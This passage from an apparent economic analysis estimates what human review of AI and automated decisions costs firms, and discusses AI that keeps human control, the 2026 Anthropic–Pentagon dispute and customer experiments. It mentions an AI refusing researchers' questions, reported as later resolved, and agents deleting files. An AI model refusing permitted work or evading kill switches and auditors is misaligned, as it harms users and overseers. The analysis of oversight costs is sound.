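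The penalty also rises faster with coverage than the formula suggests, because the wait grows faster than the workload. If the firm handles 100 cases a day and its reviewer has time for ten, raising coverage from 8% to 9.5% makes the average wait four times as long. If the loss of customers rises in proportion to the wait, from 3% to 12%, the cost of review rises from $11.20 to $14.80 per reviewed case. The penalty then grows by more than half, from 2.2% of profit to 3.5%, when coverage rises by only about a fifth.

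### Full, selective and after-the-fact review

Which cases a firm reviews can matter more than what each review costs. In the table, the same firm has 1,000 cases, and 20 of them contain a $400 mistake. Reviewers catch every mistake in the cases they review. The software refers 100 cases to them, which contain 15 of the mistakes. After-the-fact review covers the same 100 cases and causes no delay, but it recovers only half of each loss.

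| Arrangement | Labour | Profit lost to delay | Losses prevented or recovered | Net cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | $10,000 | $1,200 | $8,000 | $3,200 | 8% |
| Selective review | $1,000 | $120 | $6,000 | −$4,880 | −12% |
| After-the-fact review | $1,000 | none | $3,000 | −$2,000 | −5% |

Full review prevents the most losses but is the only arrangement that costs the firm money overall. Selective review saves the firm money because the software finds the risky cases. If it picked 100 cases at random, they would contain about two mistakes, and reviewing them would cost $320 more than it saved.

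Firms already use this arrangement. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite lenders in the 1990s that ran every application through the new software and manually underwrote the ones it did not accept. One engineer who spoke to Vorwerck lets software approve everything his agent does while coding, but he checks the agent's work himself when it affects other teams. Both rules are easy to follow, but neither guarantees that a person will do better than the software on the cases selected for review. At the car lender, underwriters did worst with the riskiest borrowers.

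Review after the fact makes sense if waiting is expensive and mistakes are easy to undo. In the example, waiting costs $1.20 per reviewed case, while acting too late loses $30, so the firm should review before the decision takes effect. A platform can easily restore a wrongly removed post, but a news story restored a day later has missed its first day of readers. A later reviewer can't undo some mistakes at all, such as an agent's deletion of the only copy of a file.

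### Why faster machines raise the penalty

A human review that takes 30 minutes becomes a larger part of the process as the machine speeds up:

| Machine's working time | Total time with review | Review's share of the total | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8.5 hours | 6% | 1.06 times |
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 75% | 4 times |
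| 1 minute | 31 minutes | 97% | 31 times |

Human review takes the same time in every row, so a customer willing to wait half an hour for it has no new reason to leave. The penalty grows mainly when each piece of work needs the result of the one before it. When the machine takes ten minutes per step, a firm that reviews every step completes 12 in an eight-hour day, while a rival that reviews none completes 48. When each step took the machine eight hours, the rival was only 6% faster. The rival also avoids the limit that Demirer and colleagues describe in software production, where a remaining human stage caps the gain from faster machines.

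To keep review at 6% of total time when the machine needs only ten minutes, the firm would have to review one case in 48. Among software developers with very high output, the share of work that people review has also fallen. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of the changes from such accounts in early 2024, but the rate later fell below 30%.

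The pressure is weaker where AI speeds up the work less. At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. Reviewers of the older code therefore had much less extra work.

Competition can raise the penalty even if nobody minds the wait. *What do we know about high frequency trading*, a research review, notes that savings from automation can reach investors as narrower spreads and smaller commissions. If similar price cuts halved the firm's profit to $20 per case, review would still cost $10.60 per reviewed case, so full review would take 53% of profit instead of 28%.

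More accurate machines would let a firm review fewer cases. They would also make full review less worthwhile, since reviewers would spend just as long on each case and find fewer mistakes. Full review roughly breaks even if one case in 36 contains a $400 mistake, but it costs the firm 18% of its profit if only one in 100 does.

### When a rival can use the difference

In a race, the 3% loss of customers in the example could become a loss of nearly all of them. A share trader who reacts a few microseconds late earns nothing from that trade. Lending is less extreme, but Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSEs Prod Lenders to Invest in Technology* reports that Franklin Raines, then chairman of Fannie Mae, said that the longer borrowers waited to hear about an approval, the more opportunity competitors had to take them. If review drove away half of the customers in the example, it would cost $30 per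 reviewed case, or 75% of profit at full coverage. Where customers prefer to be where other customers are, as in LIFFE's market for Bund futures, a firm with even a small disadvantage can eventually lose all its business.

A rule that applies to every competitor removes most of the disadvantage, because they can all raise prices to cover the cost. A delay that applies to everyone need not harm the market either. *High Frequency Trading* (2019), a bibliography, summarises a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of a speed bump, a short delay that a market imposes on orders. Orders took longer to fill, but spreads narrowed and traders offered more shares at the quoted prices. The delay involved no human judgement, so the study shows only that slower trading can accompany a better market.

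Software companies have no such common rule. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that one company, StrongDM, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A competitor that reviews every change bears a cost that StrongDM avoids, but StrongDM risks missing errors that a reviewer would have caught. *Level Up!* notes that people have criticised the quality of publicly available code produced this way.

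Rivals can also become equal when they all automate. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* describes how Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems gave small mortgage lenders tools that only the largest lenders previously had. Once any lender can buy the software, using it gives little advantage, but a lender that refuses to use it is behind nearly everyone. The article also claims that such systems cut the time to close a loan from weeks to days, a far larger reduction than the two days Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured.

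The labour cost depends on whether the firm already has reviewers with time to spare. If it does, and pays them anyway, another review costs it only the $1.20 lost to delay, and the penalty at 10% coverage falls from 2.8% of profit to 0.3%. In a surge, reviewers are scarce and each review costs more, so a firm that measures the cost in a quiet month will underestimate it for a busy one. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters" in an earlier refinancing boom as the reason the lender Countrywide built its own underwriting software.

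Liability determines how much a firm saves by preventing harm. Suppose each review costs $11.20 and reviewers stop one $1,000 mistake in every 50 cases, which prevents an average of $20 of harm per case. A firm that has to pay for all of the harm gains $8.80 from each review. A firm that pays for only a quarter of it loses $6.20, even though review still benefits society as a whole. Stricter liability can therefore turn review from a competitive penalty into an advantage, even if the law doesn't require review.

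### Applying the formula to oversight-preserving AI

An oversight-preserving AI adds to a firm's costs only when it requires human control that the firm would otherwise have removed. Suppose it requires a person to decide 100 of 1,000 cases, and the firm would have had people review 70 of those anyway. The AI then adds only the cost of reviewing the other 30. At $11.20 per case, that is 0.84% of the firm's profit, compared with 2.8% for all 100.

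Even 0.84% is a gross figure, since it doesn't subtract the losses that review prevents. Review may prevent few losses in those 30 cases, because the firm presumably thought they weren't worth reviewing. But the firm may have misjudged the risk or ignored harm to other people.

The AI may also insist on a much less burdensome rule than approval of each case. If it only refuses to disable a kill switch, raise a spending limit without permission or hide its actions from an auditor, ordinary cases need not wait for approval. The burden then comes from cases where the user had a good reason to make the change but could not quickly find someone with the authority to approve it.

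A firm that dislikes these restrictions can switch to another AI supplier. If it handles 100,000 cases a year, the 0.84% is worth $33,600 a year, so a switch that costs $100,000 in new contracts, testing and training would take about three years to pay off. A firm with ten million cases a year would recover the same amount in less than two weeks, although switching would probably cost it more. The largest customers therefore have the strongest reason to leave, and they may account for much of the supplier's revenue.

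Customers may also choose such an AI because it is more reliable. The penalty in this example is about 34 cents per case, so it would disappear if the AI avoided one more $400 mistake in every 1,200 cases. An AI that respects a person's limits in one part of a job might also be less likely to exceed its instructions elsewhere, but that is a guess.

### What customers have done so far

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest case of a customer rejecting an AI supplier over such limits. According to Fortune (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Its position on weapons amounts to requiring a human decision point, but its position on mass surveillance limits use even if a person approves each step.

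In March 2026, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and the danger to life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this concern reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, won a related case in California in August and challenged the September ruling.

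The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the company's chief financial officer estimated the blacklisting put at risk hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work alone, and possibly several billion across the business. In Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, a lawyer for the company says that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing. Anthropic made these claims when it needed to convince a judge of the harm, and the revenue figures were forecasts rather than recorded losses.

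They also reflect business customers' reaction to a government that could penalise them for using Claude, rather than the cost of review. There is no sign that these customers had found human control too slow or expensive. The case does show that one very large buyer may treat an AI's possible refusal as a defect in itself, and that the buyer's decision can affect other customers. A price cut to offset the cost of review wouldn't solve that problem.

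Many consumers moved in the opposite direction. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives figures from the research firm Sensor Tower for the days after Anthropic's refusal. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, roughly doubling in two days. On 28 February, after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were almost four times the previous day's number.

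Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) said the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unknown. Fortune reported that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, but that period includes about two months before the dispute peaked, and free users bring in no subscription revenue. Axios also reported that the Pentagon had agreed to similar red lines with OpenAI, so people may have been choosing between the two companies' public positions, with little thought for how much control either product left to its users.

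Experiments show more directly whether customers value human involvement. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank. A model produced advice on investing in personal loans, and bankers could change it before it became final. Customers visiting a branch received money to invest, made an initial choice and were then randomly assigned to see advice from the AI alone or from the AI with a banker. They followed the advice more closely when a banker had the final say, especially on riskier investments. The bankers changed the type of advice but did not reduce its average quality.

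Customers did not seem to think that the banker had made the advice better. They were just as willing to follow the same advice when the bank attributed it to a banker and didn't mention the AI. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, and a second experiment supported this explanation. A bank might therefore get the same response by having an employee approve all the advice without reading it. If so, a firm would gain business by appearing to oversee its AI, and paying for careful review would bring in no more.

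The bank's customers also paid nothing for the advice. In *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2024) asked people how much they would pay for share price forecasts. Participants valued an algorithm's forecasts more highly than human ones. The results don't necessarily conflict, since someone can believe that an algorithm forecasts better and still want a person involved when their own money is at risk.

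Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, reports three experiments in which a total of 841 people chose between human and algorithmic agents that left them more or less control and offered larger or smaller benefits. They showed little sign of disliking algorithms by default. How much benefit they would give up for more control depended on whether the decision was about money or romance.

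None of these experiments tested whether a business would pay more for an AI that refuses to bypass human control. A useful test would offer firms two agents that are identical except that one requires human approval for certain actions, and would randomly vary the price difference between them. It would have to run long enough for the firms to see both the delays the approvals cause and any errors they prevent.

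### Ranges by type of process

For now, the best estimates come from individual processes. The figures below are gross costs unless stated otherwise, and they assume that rivals do not have to carry out the same review.

| Process | A person decides every case | A lighter arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Races between fast traders | Nearly all the income from races | Close to zero with preset limits, if they add no more delay than rivals' checks |
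| Car lending | About 9% of loan profit, before underwriters' pay | From a small gain to a loss of about 2% when people decide one loan in ten |
| Mortgages | About two days per completed purchase loan; effect on profit unknown | Less, if software approves the simple loans |
| Content moderation | About 65 cents per removal | About 9 cents per removal if people decide only appeals |
| Coding agents | From zero to about 20% of pull requests | Under 0.5% if people approve only irreversible actions |
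| Code review | 24% of pull requests to keep the old coverage, 46% to keep the old rate of comments | Unmeasured |
| Tenant applications | $25 per application | $0.50 to $1.25 with appeals or opt-outs |

Some of the figures are based on invented inputs. The tenant figures assume half an hour per case at $50 an hour, and the 9 cents assumes an appeal takes five times as much work as a first decision. The code review figures assume the company could not have found more reviewers. The car lending figures are for underwriters who replace the software, not for people who review its decisions.

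The range for coding agents is wide because nobody knows how much of the 25% difference in output is due to the prompts. The 0.5% figure is based on the assumption that the loss shrinks in proportion to the number of prompts, which falls from about 20 per task to one every three tasks. That may be too optimistic for agents that work overnight, since a single unanswered prompt can stop them until morning.
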